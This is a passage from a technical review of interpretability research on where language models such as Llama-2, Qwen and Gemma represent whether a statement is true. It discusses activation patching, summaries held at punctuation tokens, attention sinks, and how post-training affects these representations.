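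A source statement about an unrelated place would help to separate these explanations. If the full stop of "The city of Paris is in France." held only the location of Paris, then copying it into the Chicago statement would make the model compare France with Canada at the colon, and the verdict should stay FALSE. If it held a general record that the statement is true, the verdict should change to TRUE. However, the verdict would also change to TRUE if the full stop held both the city's actual country and the country named in the statement, not yet compared. The Chicago and Toronto statements cannot distinguish any of these cases, because the city's location and the truth of the statement change together.

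In the 2023 version of their paper, Marks and Tegmark proposed that the model computes the truth value and stores it at the end of the clause. In the 2024 version, they wrote only that the states store a representation of it. The later wording fits the evidence better, because a patched state contains the results of all earlier computation, wherever the model did it. They devoted the rest of the paper to testing the hypothesis, partly by shifting the group (b) states along a truth direction and checking whether the model's verdict changed accordingly.

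### One pair of statements per map

The map for Llama-2-13B has the tokens of a single prompt along its axis, from "Chicago/Toronto" to the colon. The appendix has a fuller set of maps in the same form, each shown with one false statement. Marks and Tegmark don't mention averaging over pairs of statements, so each map appears to be based on one true statement and one false one.

This limits how much we can conclude from the details. Chicago and Toronto are both large, well-known cities. A less familiar city might need more layers of processing before its country becomes available, so group (b) would start at a higher layer. One map can't show how much the boundaries vary from city to city, so the difference between an upper limit of layer 14 and one of layer 15 may well be meaningless. The map also can't show how often the pattern fails to appear.

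The evidence is stronger for the broad pattern than for the exact layers. The appendix covers three sizes of Llama-2 and two kinds of statement, and the end-of-statement pattern appears in five of the six cases. The 2023 version used an older model, the original LLaMA-13B, where group (b) covered layers 7 to 13. It measured the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, without taking logarithms. Three groups appeared there too, so they don't depend on the logarithm.

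The 2023 version used a less suitable pair of statements. The false one was "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'floor'." and the true one had "one" in place of "floor". Because the changed word came last, only the closing punctuation could provide evidence of a summary, and its state might have held only that word. The 2024 pair changes the subject instead, so its map is better evidence for group (b), although it also rests on one pair.

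### Why they chose the full stop in layer 15

Marks and Tegmark chose the state at the full stop after layer 15, the highest state in group (b), for further study in Llama-2-13B. In the 2023 version, they explained that they preferred the highest layer because more layers had contributed to it, so it was likely to contain the model's most enriched representation of truth. This criterion differs from choosing the state with the largest patching effect.

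Marks and Tegmark could also have used the states at "Canada", since group (b) covers both the last word and the full stop. They preferred the full stop because of what they saw when they first looked at the states using principal component analysis. This method finds the directions along which a large set of vectors differ most. Plotting each vector by its position along the top two directions reduces thousands of numbers per statement to one point on a page. When they plotted states from the last word, the top directions sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" formed their own cluster, whether they were true or false.

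The full stop avoids most of this problem. It's the same token in every statement, so its starting vector is always the same, and any difference between two full stops must come from the text before them. Attention can still carry the country's name to the full stop.

At the full stop in layer 15, true and false city statements separated clearly in the top two directions. This result uses the whole dataset of 1,496 statements, so it partly addresses the concern about relying on a single pair. The prompts for this analysis also left out the solved examples, so the states differed even though nothing indicated that the model would be asked whether the statements were true. The results were much the same from the early-middle to the late-middle layers.

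The states showed no useful structure in the first few layers. The states for true and false statements then separated quickly in the early-middle layers. This happened later for statements that joined two claims with "and", as one would expect if the model has to evaluate both parts before the whole. Like probes, these plots cannot show that the model uses the information.

### What has to happen between the city and the full stop

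The map shows information about the city at one place and then at another, but not how the model gets from the word "Chicago" to a signal that something is wrong with "Canada". In between, the model must at least recall where Chicago is and compare that with what the statement claims.

Researchers have studied recall mainly with prompts that the model completes, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, published in June 2026, summarises the usual account, which adds detail to the one Meng and colleagues proposed. In this account, attention in the early layers first gathers the parts of a name at its last token. MLPs then add facts there, a step known as enrichment. After information about what the prompt asks for reaches the end of the prompt, the state there draws the requested fact from the enriched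 state.

On this account, group (a) would contain two kinds of state for the Chicago statement. In the earliest layers, the state at "Chicago" represents little more than the word. A few layers later, it may also include the city's country, its U.S. state and much else. Patching has a strong effect in both cases, so the map cannot show in which layers the change happens. The gathering step does little here because each city name is a single token.

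The last step has to be different, because the model isn't asked where Chicago is. The model could make the comparison in at least two ways. Attention could copy Chicago's location to the position of "Canada", where an MLP would detect that the two countries differ. Alternatively, an attention head at "Canada" could search the earlier words for something located in Canada. It would find a match at "Toronto" but not at "Chicago", so how strongly it attends to the city would indicate whether the city is in Canada. Either mechanism would make the states at the end of the statement differ between the two runs, and so produce a group (b).

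Word order can affect where models recall facts. In "The city of Chicago is in Canada.", the relation ("is in") comes after the city. Earlier research that the 2026 paper reviews found that, with this order, models can also recall facts at the words for the relation and at the end of the prompt, using deeper layers. Some of the recall in the Chicago statement may therefore happen at "in", at "Canada" or at the full stop. Groups (a) and (b) are separated by position, so the division between them may not match the division between recall and comparison.

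### Whether recall is an orderly stage

These results suggest that the lower layers recall the fact, the next ones compare it with the statement, and the upper ones prepare the answer. The 2026 paper tests the recall step in two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each model, the researchers selected 2,000 factual prompts that it completed correctly with a single token. They then tested which layers had to process the name for the model to answer correctly.

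The researchers first found the layer after which the name needed no more processing. They froze the state at the name after a given layer and supplied that same state to every later layer. If the model still answered "German" for Angela Merkel, further processing at her name was unnecessary. They took the earliest layer that passed this test as the point where processing of the name ended.

To find out which earlier layers were necessary, they used a second prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. They let only a few chosen layers process Merkel's name, each taking its input directly from the previous chosen layer. The skipped layers received the states for Gates instead. If the answer was still "German", the skipped layers were unnecessary. In their example, jumping from the starting vector to layer 5 produced "English", so that skip was too large. Jumping to layer 4 worked,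 and from there the model could jump to layer 8. Repeating this search gave a path, a short list of layers that was enough to produce the answer.

They then ran the search again without requiring the path to end as early as possible. This often produced a second path through deeper layers. The averages for the two models were as follows.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
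| Layer at which the name is ready | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Steps in the path, counting the starting vector | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80% | 83% |
| Layer at which the alternative path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

This early recall fits reasonably well with where the groups of states were found in Llama-2-13B. If recall at the city's name is usually complete within the first quarter of the layers, the fact is available in time for group (b), which began at layer 8 of 40 in the 2023 version. The comparison is loose, since the models and tasks differ, and in some cases recall in the newer models took until layer 15 or even 20.

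The other results make it harder to treat the lower part of the map as a single stage. The finished state at the name was often not enough to produce a correct answer. When the researchers supplied that state to all later layers but left Gates's states in all the earlier ones, Llama answered wrongly in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%. Later positions had evidently been reading the name while the model was still processing it. About 15% of the paths required the correct name to be visible to later positions in layer 0, before the model could have recalled much about it, so those positions may have used the name to do some of the recall themselves.

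In a truth map, this would make group (a) fade gradually. A patch at "Chicago" in layer 6 can't undo what the model has already copied from there to the end of the statement in layers 1 to 5. A weaker effect in layer 6 would then be a sign that the model copies the information over many layers, even if the state at "Chicago" contained all the necessary information.

The alternative paths show that a layer can contribute to recall without being indispensable. For about a third of the prompts, the researchers found at least one working path that combined the beginning of one path with the end of another. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* offers this as an explanation for the older puzzle of why the best layers for editing a fact are often not the ones that patching identifies as its location. An edit may succeed wherever it interrupts a necessary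 step, whether or not the model stores the fact there.

The evidence is stronger for some parts of the title than for others. Two thirds of Llama's normal paths skipped no layers, so the claim that recall jumps over layers applies mostly to Qwen. The search always took the largest possible skip and didn't try every combination, so there may be more alternative paths than it found. It's also unclear whether a model uses the deeper paths when nobody interferes with it. They may be leftovers from training that work only under these artificial conditions. Their depth also depended on the method. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with the latest state for Merkel instead of Gates's states, the alternative paths in Llama ended at layer 17.7 on average, almost four layers later, with about the same number of steps.

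None of this changes the order of the three groups. Information in a transformer can only move to later positions and higher layers, so anything that depends on the city must leave the city's position before it reaches the end of the statement, and it reaches the colon either from there or directly from the city. Redundant recall would produce the same order on a patching map, even if the model were still recalling facts about Chicago at one position while it had already begun comparing them with "Canada" at another.

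## Evidence that the end of a statement holds a summary of it

In Llama-2-13B, patching the full stop changed the verdict on the Chicago statement (group (b)), although a full stop means almost nothing by itself. One explanation is that language models use such tokens to store summaries. Attention heads at the closing token gather information from the clause before it, and heads at later positions then read that token instead of every word in the clause.

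Most direct tests of this idea used tasks other than judging whether statements are true, such as recognising sentiment, applying short sets of rules and completing rhymes. Their results differ a good deal between models.

### Sentiment at commas and full stops

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues named this behaviour the "summarization motif" in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). They compare the closing token to the classification token that the designers of BERT, an older kind of language model, added to represent a whole text. Models like GPT-2 have no such token, but training seems to give some ordinary commas, full stops and nouns a similar role.

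Tigges and colleagues first noticed this in GPT-2 Small, with prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". Some heads at the last position read "incredible" and "enjoyed" directly. But two heads in layer 7 also copied the sentiment of those words to the second "movie", where a head in layer 8 read it. They traced this route with path patching, which changes only one component's influence on another. Patching the two layer-7 heads this way shifted the logit difference by 7% and 4%, so the route through "movie" was minor.

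Summaries mattered more in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on a task with two people. In one prompt, Carl hates parties and avoids them, Jack loves parties and joins them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The prompt ends with "Jack feels very", and the model should give "excited" a higher probability than "nervous". Attention heads at the final "Jack" and at "feels" attended mostly to the comma right after "Jack loves parties". Heads at the end of the prompt then read from those two positions.

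The researchers compared the commas with the words before them by patching in activations from a prompt with the two preferences reversed. Patching the whole phrases, including the commas, reduced the logit difference by 75%. Patching only the words reduced it by 38%, and patching only the two commas reduced it by 37%, so the commas contributed about as much as all the words before them. The two smaller effects add up to the larger one, which suggests that the words and the commas contributed separately. If each had been a backup for the other, patching only one of them would have had much less effect.

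This experiment worked only because Tigges and colleagues froze the attention patterns, keeping the attention weights from the unpatched run and changing only the information that the heads copied. A head sets its attention weights by comparing the state at its own position with the states at earlier ones, so patching a comma can change how much attention the comma receives as well as what the head copies from it. Without freezing, the heads might attend less to a patched comma and copy from the unpatched words instead. Patching the commas would then have little effect, even in a model that normally relies on them.

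With attention frozen, the result does not show how well the model could do without the commas if its attention could shift to other tokens. Freezing also hides any information in the attention weights themselves, such as whether a head at "Canada" found a matching city.

The full stop mattered more when more text came after it. Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences about a red hat or a bicycle ride after each preference, then compared the effects of patching the full stops and patching the phrases before them.

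| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Effect of full stops relative to phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With no extra text, the full stops had less than a third of the phrases' effect, and with 22 extra tokens they had slightly more effect than the phrases. The ratio doesn't show whether the full stops' effect grew or the phrases' effect shrank, and Tigges and colleagues call these results only a first step. The trend is still relevant to patching experiments on truth, because only "This statement is:" comes after the full stop in the Chicago prompt, and the model might rely on a summary less there than it would in a longer text.

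The researchers also tested real film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 10,662 one-sentence reviews. They added "Review Sentiment:" to each review and kept those that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Then they ablated the sentiment direction, a direction in the space of hidden states along which positive and negative texts separate. In a separate test, they replaced the whole hidden state at every comma with the average comma state.

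| Ablation | Fall in logit difference | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, all tokens | 71% | 38 |
| Random directions, all tokens | under 1% | under 1 |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | 18% | 18 |
| Whole state, commas only | 17% | 19 |

Tigges and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the model's ability to use the sentiment direction on this task depends on the commas (18 out of 38), but measured by logit difference the share is only about a quarter (18 out of 71). Even a quarter is a lot, given that nobody had placed these commas at the ends of sentiment phrases. Removing one direction did about as much damage as replacing the whole state, so most of what the commas contributed seems to lie along that direction. The baselines don't include ablating the same number of ordinary words, though, so it's unclear how much more a comma contributes than a typical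 word in a review.

Sentiment is also easier to summarise than truth. "Loves" is already positive, so a comma could hold a copy of that word's sentiment. No single word in "The city of Chicago is in Canada." is false, so a summary of the statement's truth would have to combine at least the city and the country. The comma in the story about Jack probably holds slightly more than a copy, because heads at "Jack" must be able to tell Jack's comma from Carl's.

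### Short sets of rules

In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025), Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues used a task closer to judging statements. Each prompt in the RuleTaker dataset gives some facts and rules and then asks a question, as in "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The answer is True, False or Unknown. They fine-tuned three small models on this dataset because the original models did badly on it.

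Researchers tested the role of punctuation by setting hidden states to zero after one layer and letting the later layers continue. They zeroed only the states at full stops and question marks to test whether the punctuation was necessary, and the states at all other tokens to test whether it was sufficient.

| | GPT-2 Small | DeepSeek-Coder | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 1.3 billion | 2 billion |
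| Accuracy before fine-tuning | 27% | 44% | 45% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Layers where punctuation was sufficient | 7 to 11 | first and last | 12, 15 and 17 |
| Layers where it was both necessary and sufficient | 5 of 12 | 1 of 24 | none |

The result for GPT-2 is weaker evidence for summaries than it first appears. Chauhan and colleagues tested the two punctuation marks separately and found that the question mark alone was necessary and sufficient in the last five layers. The question mark appears to be the last token in the prompt format they describe, so it would matter this much in the final layers even if the model did not summarise sentences at their full stops.

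The full stops were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4. In layer 7, full stops alone were enough for high accuracy, and the researchers suggest that information passes from them to the question mark in that layer. This is difficult to reconcile with the architecture, because a full stop that comes before the question cannot contain anything about it, and zeroing all the other states should leave the later layers with no record of the question. The model may have been able to score well without the question, or some of the prompts may have had a full stop after the question.

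Zeroing full stops can also mislead, because it can ruin an answer even when another state holds all the information the model needs. In layer 4, GPT-2 answered well when the question mark was the only state left, but zeroing just the full stops ruined its answers. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the ordinary words "dilute" the question mark. When they kept the question mark and zeroed the full stops, accuracy fell as they increased the share of other tokens left intact from one in 15 to four in five. Another problem is that a state of all zeros is unlike anything the model normally processes.

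They avoided this problem in a separate activation patching experiment. The receiving text might begin "Dave is nice." and the source text "Ben is purple." They copied only the state at the first full stop, asked "Is Ben purple?", and counted how often the model answered as if it had read the source text. In GPT-2, this rate peaked in layer 4. In DeepSeek, it was just above 20% in the earliest layers, jumped to about 60% in layer 4, then fell back to 20%. Patching the full stop had almost no effect in Gemma.

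They also patched the words of the first sentence without its full stop. This worked well in the early layers of all three models but much less well in later layers. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, the drop coincided with the peak at the full stop, as expected if the information moves from the words to the full stop. The maps of Llama-2-13B show a similar shift from the city to the end of the statement.

To answer the question about Ben, the model has to get information about both Ben and purple from the full stop, which must therefore hold at least part of the sentence's content. But the prompt presents "Ben is purple" as a fact, so the model has nothing to check against its own knowledge. The experiment supports the idea that the full stop holds a summary of the sentence, without showing that the summary includes whether the sentence is true.

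Another reason for caution is that the models were fine-tuned extensively on texts made of very short sentences, each ending in a full stop, and may have learned to use the full stops as a result. Chauhan and Geiger had earlier found, in *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens*, that information about rules and sentences collects at full stops. But they also fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, and on the same dataset, so their result doesn't rule this out.

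It's also unclear why the three models differ. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that models with short context windows, which can process less text at once, depend more on compressing it. They put the windows in the order GPT-2, DeepSeek, Gemma, which would match the results, but their own comparison lists 1,000 tokens for GPT-2, 16,000 for DeepSeek and 8,000 for Gemma. Tigges and colleagues expected the opposite trend, with summaries becoming more important as context windows grow. The models also differ in size and fine-tuning. Chauhan and colleagues adjusted all of GPT-2's parameters but far fewer of the parameters in the other two.

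### Rhymes and the line break

A closing token can also contain information that the model doesn't use. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studies how models complete rhyming couplets. If the first line ends with "fright" and a line break, the second line should end with a word like "night". A model could store the rhyme at the line break, before it begins the second line, or look back at "fright" when it needs the rhyme.

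The researchers ran the model with a first line that ended in a different word, such as "fear", and patched states from that run in at either the last word or the line break. They then counted how often the second line rhymed with the new word. The results below are for Qwen3, a family of open models, and each patch replaced the states in every layer at the chosen position.

| Qwen3 size (parameters) | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
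|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rhyme after patching the last word | 1% | 15% | 42% | 53% | 63% | 76% |
| New rhyme after patching the line break | 7% | 2% | 7% | 2% | 7% | 1% |

Patching the last word had more effect in larger models, while patching the line break had almost no effect at any size. The patch covered every layer, so a wrong choice of layer can't explain this. The comma can't explain it either, because Qwen3's tokenizer combines the comma and the line break into a single token. Yet probes could predict the coming rhyme from the line break, and they were more accurate in larger models. The largest Qwen3 model had the information at the line break but apparently took the rhyme from the last word.

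Llama-3 gave the same result at all four sizes, up to 70 billion parameters. Google's Gemma-3 did too at its three smaller sizes, but in its 27-billion-parameter version, patching the line break redirected 67% of the rhymes with all layers patched, and 63% in the best single layer, layer 33 of 62. The effect of the last word dropped sharply around layer 30, just as the effect of the line break rose. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They used path patching to change only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break, and the model produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, about nine tenths of the effect of replacing the line break's whole state in the best layer.

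Their estimates come from only five pairs of words, with 20 completions for each, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the contrast between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is far too large to be noise, and it appeared again when they added an average difference between rhymes to the states instead of patching them.

Qwen3 may still summarise factual statements, despite the negative result on rhymes. A rhyme depends on the sound of one word, so a model gains little by copying it to the next token. To process a statement about a city, the model must combine information from different words, and storing the combined result could save computation later. The methods also differ, since Tigges and colleagues prevented attention heads from shifting their attention away from the commas, whereas the models in the rhyme experiment could still read the original last word after a patch at the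 line break. The rhyme result does show that models don't always read the information in their closing tokens.

### Other reasons punctuation could matter

Punctuation might be important to a model without summarising anything, possibly because it acts as an attention sink. Wong, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, define sinks as tokens that receive disproportionate attention despite having little relevant meaning. The first token of a text is the usual example.

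A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the head learns to put its weight on a harmless token when no token is relevant. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that punctuation in the translation model NLLB-200 received attention in proportion to how common it was in the training data. This suggests that the attention reflected the punctuation's frequency more than any information it held. Heavy attention to a full stop is therefore poor evidence that the full stop contains a summary.

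Removing punctuation doesn't distinguish a sink from a summary either. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues found in *LLM-Microscope* that deleting commas, articles and other minor words lowered scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and on BABILong-4k, a test that uses long texts. But deleting a comma would remove both any summary it held and a place for surplus attention to go. Zeroing has the same problem. The dilution effect in GPT-2 might be a sign of a sink, if attention that normally goes to the full stops went to ordinary words instead and added irrelevant information to the answer.

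Patching between matched prompts shows whether the content of a comma's state matters or the comma only absorbs attention. If it only absorbs attention, replacing its state with that of a comma from another prompt should make no difference. When Tigges and colleagues froze attention, the commas received the same amount of it as before, but changing what the heads copied from them moved the logit difference by −37%. The patched full stop in DeepSeek likewise made the model answer questions about a sentence that was not in its prompt.

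A token can be a sink and also carry information. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, point out that the usual explanations of sinks fit a sink at the first token better than later sinks, whose presence depends on the text. They propose that a later sink attracts attention from the tokens after it and adds the same vector, a "tag", to all of them. Deeper layers can then use the tag to tell which tokens belong together. In their simplest example, a small network has to average only the numbers that come after a separator. The separator tags those numbers, and the next layer averages the tagged ones.

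A tag that marked only the start of a new sentence would be the same after a true statement as after a false one, so patching it would not change a verdict. The later version of the paper, *Attention Sinks*, adds probing experiments in which tags contained information such as whether a statement was true. Probes can't show whether the model uses that information, but if it does, the full stop passes a summary to every token that attends to it. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* offers indirect evidence that some sinks carry content. Its detector of false output relied mainly on sinks with large value vectors, which are the vectors that attention heads copy from a position. A sink that only absorbed attention would need to add very little, so it could have a small value vector.

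Punctuation may also provide extra room for computation, since every additional token, whatever it means, gives the model another position at which to run all its layers. Chauhan and colleagues mention this possibility but don't test it. Patching is less useful for telling this apart from a stored summary, because a position used as workspace would also contain intermediate results, and replacing them could change the answer. The experiment with irrelevant sentences is more informative because it gave Pythia-2.8b 22 extra tokens. If the full stop mattered only as extra room, those tokens should have made it less important. Instead, its importance relative to the phrase rose about fourfold, which fits better with a stored summary that the model reads from further away.

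## How the locations differ between models, datasets and training stages

Marks and Tegmark patched three sizes of Llama-2, including the 13-billion-parameter model used for the Chicago map. For each size, they mapped one statement about a city and one about the translation of a Spanish word. Patching at the closing punctuation affected the true-or-false answer for both statements in the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models, but only for the city statement in the 70-billion-parameter model.

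The maps of the two smaller models look alike, but the underlying states may differ. Marks and Tegmark plotted the end-of-statement states for comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In Llama-2-7B, the states clustered by words in the sentence, such as "eighty". In Llama-2-13B, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". Both kinds separated along a common direction only in Llama-2-70B. The largest model therefore had the most general representation of truth at the end of a statement, yet it is the only one that seemed not to use the full stop for one kind of statement.

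### Why Llama-2-70B might not use the full stop for translations

Marks and Tegmark call the 70B model's behaviour context-dependent but don't explain it. It could be chance, because each map appears to be based on one pair of statements. If so, the effect at the full stop should reappear in an average over many pairs.

A larger model may also rely less on a summary. To check a translation, attention heads at the final colon could read the Spanish and English words directly and compare them. Patching the Spanish word would then have an effect until the layers where patching the colon starts to have one, with no intermediate position mattering in between. The full stop should also matter more when irrelevant text separates the statement from the question, as the full stop did for sentiment in Pythia-2.8b.

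Alternatively, several positions could share the information. Patching any one of them would then have little effect, but patching the English word, the closing punctuation and the words "This statement is" together would have a large effect.

The model might also rely on how expected the English word is. The truth of a translation statement has a correlation of 0.95 with its log probability under Llama-2-70B, compared with 0.85 for city statements. The model predicts the English word at the quotation mark just before it, and at the colon it could compare that prediction with the actual word. If so, patching the quotation mark should change the verdict. Negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would require at least one more step.

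Another experiment by Marks and Tegmark gives some support to the idea of shared information. They took a truth direction from city statements and their negations, then shifted all the group (b) states of Llama-2-70B along it while the model judged translations. This moved the average verdict 81% of the way from false to true, and 95% of the way from true to false. The states at the end of a translation statement can therefore influence this model's verdict, at least when researchers change many of them at once. The experiment can't show that the model normally relies on those states, since a strong enough shift might work even where the model itself stores little information.

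Model size alone is unlikely to explain the differences, because larger models can rely more on a closing token in one family but not in another. In Ma and Rui's rhyme experiments, only the largest of the Gemma-3 models used the line break, and the largest Llama-3 model did not. In the three larger Llama-3 models, patching the last word at the most effective layer redirected about 85% to 90% of the rhymes.

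### Two newer models and seven datasets

Du and colleagues provide much broader evidence by averaging maps of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 over many pairs. They used seven datasets: city statements and Spanish translations, the negated versions of both, two sets of comparisons between numbers, and a mixed set of facts from fine-tuning data. They wanted to find where the models store knowledge and whether post-training changes this. Their procedure is almost the same as Marks and Tegmark's, though whether such maps show knowledge or truth is a separate question.

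In every dataset, the strong effects appeared at the subject, the object and the last token of the prompt, which for city statements are the city, the country and the colon. The effects at the city and the colon are unsurprising, since they appear in every patching map of this kind.

The effect at the country is more informative. In six of the seven datasets, only the subject differs within a pair, so patching the state at the object can change the verdict only after attention has moved information about the subject there. The state at the country could then hold either the result of a comparison or only the information needed to make one.

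This agrees with half of Marks and Tegmark's finding. Their group (b) covers the last word and the full stop, and the last word of a city statement is its object, the country. Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B therefore all combine information about the city with the country at the country's position.

The object also had a strong effect in the negated statements, but this doesn't show that its state takes "not" into account. Both statements in a pair contain "not", so the patch doesn't test the effect of adding or removing it. The state at "France" in "The city of Seattle is not in France." might record only that Seattle and France don't match, and the model could apply the negation later. Patching would turn FALSE into TRUE whether the model applies the negation at the object or afterward.

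### The missing full stop

Du and colleagues do not list the full stop among the influential positions, and they later write that patching influences the output only at the knowledge-related tokens and the last token. Their token pattern for city statements includes the full stop, so they could have seen an effect there. In the translations, the closing quotation mark and the full stop formed a single token.

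The effect may be missing partly because their colour scale leaves the lower half of the range blank. The lowest values on such a map should be close to the score of the unpatched false run, and the highest close to that of the true run, so the cut-off is at a recovery of about 0.5. With the invented scores used earlier, −4 for the false run and +3 for the true run, patching a full stop with a recovery of 0.45 would raise the score to −0.85. The odds of FALSE over TRUE would fall from 55:1 to about 2:1, but the cell would still be blank.

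A moderate effect of this kind is plausible because the country comes before the full stop. When researchers patch the country in layer 8, the change can reach the colon both directly and through the full stop in later layers. Patching the full stop changes only the second route. If the two routes mattered about equally, the country would appear on the map and the full stop could fall just below the cut-off. If nearly all of the effect passed through the full stop, it would appear as clearly as the country. The blank cells are therefore evidence that the full stop doesn't carry most of the information in these two models, but it could still carry a third or even nearly half of it.

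In another experiment, Du and colleagues may have changed the models' verdicts by editing hidden states at the full stop. They learned a truth direction from other datasets, then added it to hidden states to turn FALSE into TRUE or subtracted it to do the reverse. For city statements, this produced 83% of the largest possible change in the verdict in Llama-3.1-8B and 65% in Mistral-7B. According to their appendix, they made these changes at the last token of the statement, which would be the full stop, but the main text says they learned the direction at the last token of the prompt. If the appendix is right, changing the hidden state at the full stop can affect the verdict in both models, at least when the change is large.

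The difference between Llama-2 and the two newer models is certain only for the strongest effects. Plotting recovery from the existing runs without the cut-off would largely settle whether it also holds for weaker ones.

### Before and after post-training

Du and colleagues mapped each model at three training stages. The base model has had no post-training, the SFT model has had only supervised fine-tuning (further training on example responses), and the instruct model has been through every stage. The base and instruct maps correlated at 0.981 to 0.999 across the seven datasets and both model families. The base and SFT maps correlated at 0.968 to 0.998, with one exception.

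Some of this similarity is guaranteed. Even two unrelated models with the same number of layers would share the predictable parts of the map, and setting the lower half of each map to zero removes many of the places where they could differ. The maps look less similar when judged by the largest difference in any single cell, which Du and colleagues also report. At the subject and object, it reached 0.5 between the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B for "smaller than" statements, which is at least a fifth of the full range of their scale. Post-training seems to leave the positions unchanged, but it may change the strength of the effect in particular layers.

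Facts that the models saw during fine-tuning gave the same result. The mixed dataset consists of 100 true statements that GPT-4o extracted from the fine-tuning data, along with a false version of each. All the correlations on this dataset were above 0.99. They should have been lower if post-training had stored these facts in new places.

The only exception was the SFT version of Mistral-7B on negated translations, where the correlation with the base map was −0.08. This model tended to answer TRUE even after false statements, so patching had little left to change. The plotting method adds to the problem by spreading whatever range the scores cover across 20 bins, so when the scores are close together, small random differences fill the whole colour scale. The average also covers only 15 pairs. The exception is therefore a failure of the measurement and can't show that fine-tuning moved the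 locations.

#### Copying states from one model into another

Two models can have the same patching map but store different things at the same positions. To test this, Du and colleagues ran the base model on the true statement and inserted one of its hidden states into the post-trained model's run on the false statement. This is possible because the two models have the same architecture and the post-trained model began as a copy of the base model. They also copied states from the post-trained model into the base model.

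Patching states from the base model into the post-trained model nearly always recovered the verdict score, but patching in the other direction often failed to. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the original representations usable while also developing new ones, which the base model's later layers can't use.

Successful patches from the base model into the post-trained model are stronger evidence than failed patches in the other direction. A state from the base model is very unlikely to produce the right verdict unless the post-trained model's later layers still use the same format. The failures might occur because the post-trained model stores the fact in a new form, or because its state contains unrelated changes that disrupt the base model. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by copying a state from the post-trained model into the base model while both process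 the same true statement. If the base model's answer got worse, the patch itself would be causing damage.

Truth directions also transfer well from base to instruct models. Shifting the states of Llama-3.1-8B's instruct model along a direction learned from the base model produced 90% of the possible change for city statements, compared with 88% for the instruct model's own direction. Across six datasets, the effects of the two directions never differed by more than 4 percentage points.

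The direction for refusing requests behaved very differently from the truth direction. Adding the instruct model's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in a test, while adding the base model's refusal direction made it refuse 8%. Post-training can change a direction a good deal, so the stability of the truth direction is more meaningful.

### Readable depth and effective depth

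Patching studies of true and false statements cover few model families, but several papers from 2026 report the layers where probes can read truth in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) looked for the layer where a single direction best separated true from false statements. He used 250 pairs of statements that differ in their last word and read the model's state at the full stop after it. In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) looked for the first layer where a truth direction became reliable on simple arithmetic statements, which he defined as an AUC of at least 0.90. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one.

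| Model | Layers in the model | Readable layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Most readable, factual statements (Vicidomini)* | | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 12 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 13 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 16 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 17 | 47% |
| *First reliable, arithmetic (Bae)* | | | |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 32 | 14 | 44% |
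| Llama-3.3-70B | 80 | 21 | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 20 | 48% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | 18 | 50% |

Truth becomes readable near the middle of most of these models, and the location varies about as much within a family as between families. The clearest exception is Llama-3.3-70B, where truth becomes readable at layer 21, about the same layer number as in the much smaller models, with 59 layers after it.

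In Vicidomini's comparisons, the peak stayed in the same layer after post-training. It was in layer 17 for the base, coding and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-3B, and in layer 12 for both versions of Gemma-2-2B. In Gemma, the AUC of the single direction rose from 0.78 to 0.88, so truth became easier to read from that layer.

A difference of two or three layers between model families means little, because the order of the families can change with the dataset. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, performed best at layer 14 for Llama-3.1-8B, 16 for a Mistral model and 19 for a Qwen model. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the best layers were 17, 15 and 21 respectively. On an easier synthetic dataset, several late layers reached a perfect score, so the choice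 of a "best" layer was arbitrary.

#### What a probe can read too early

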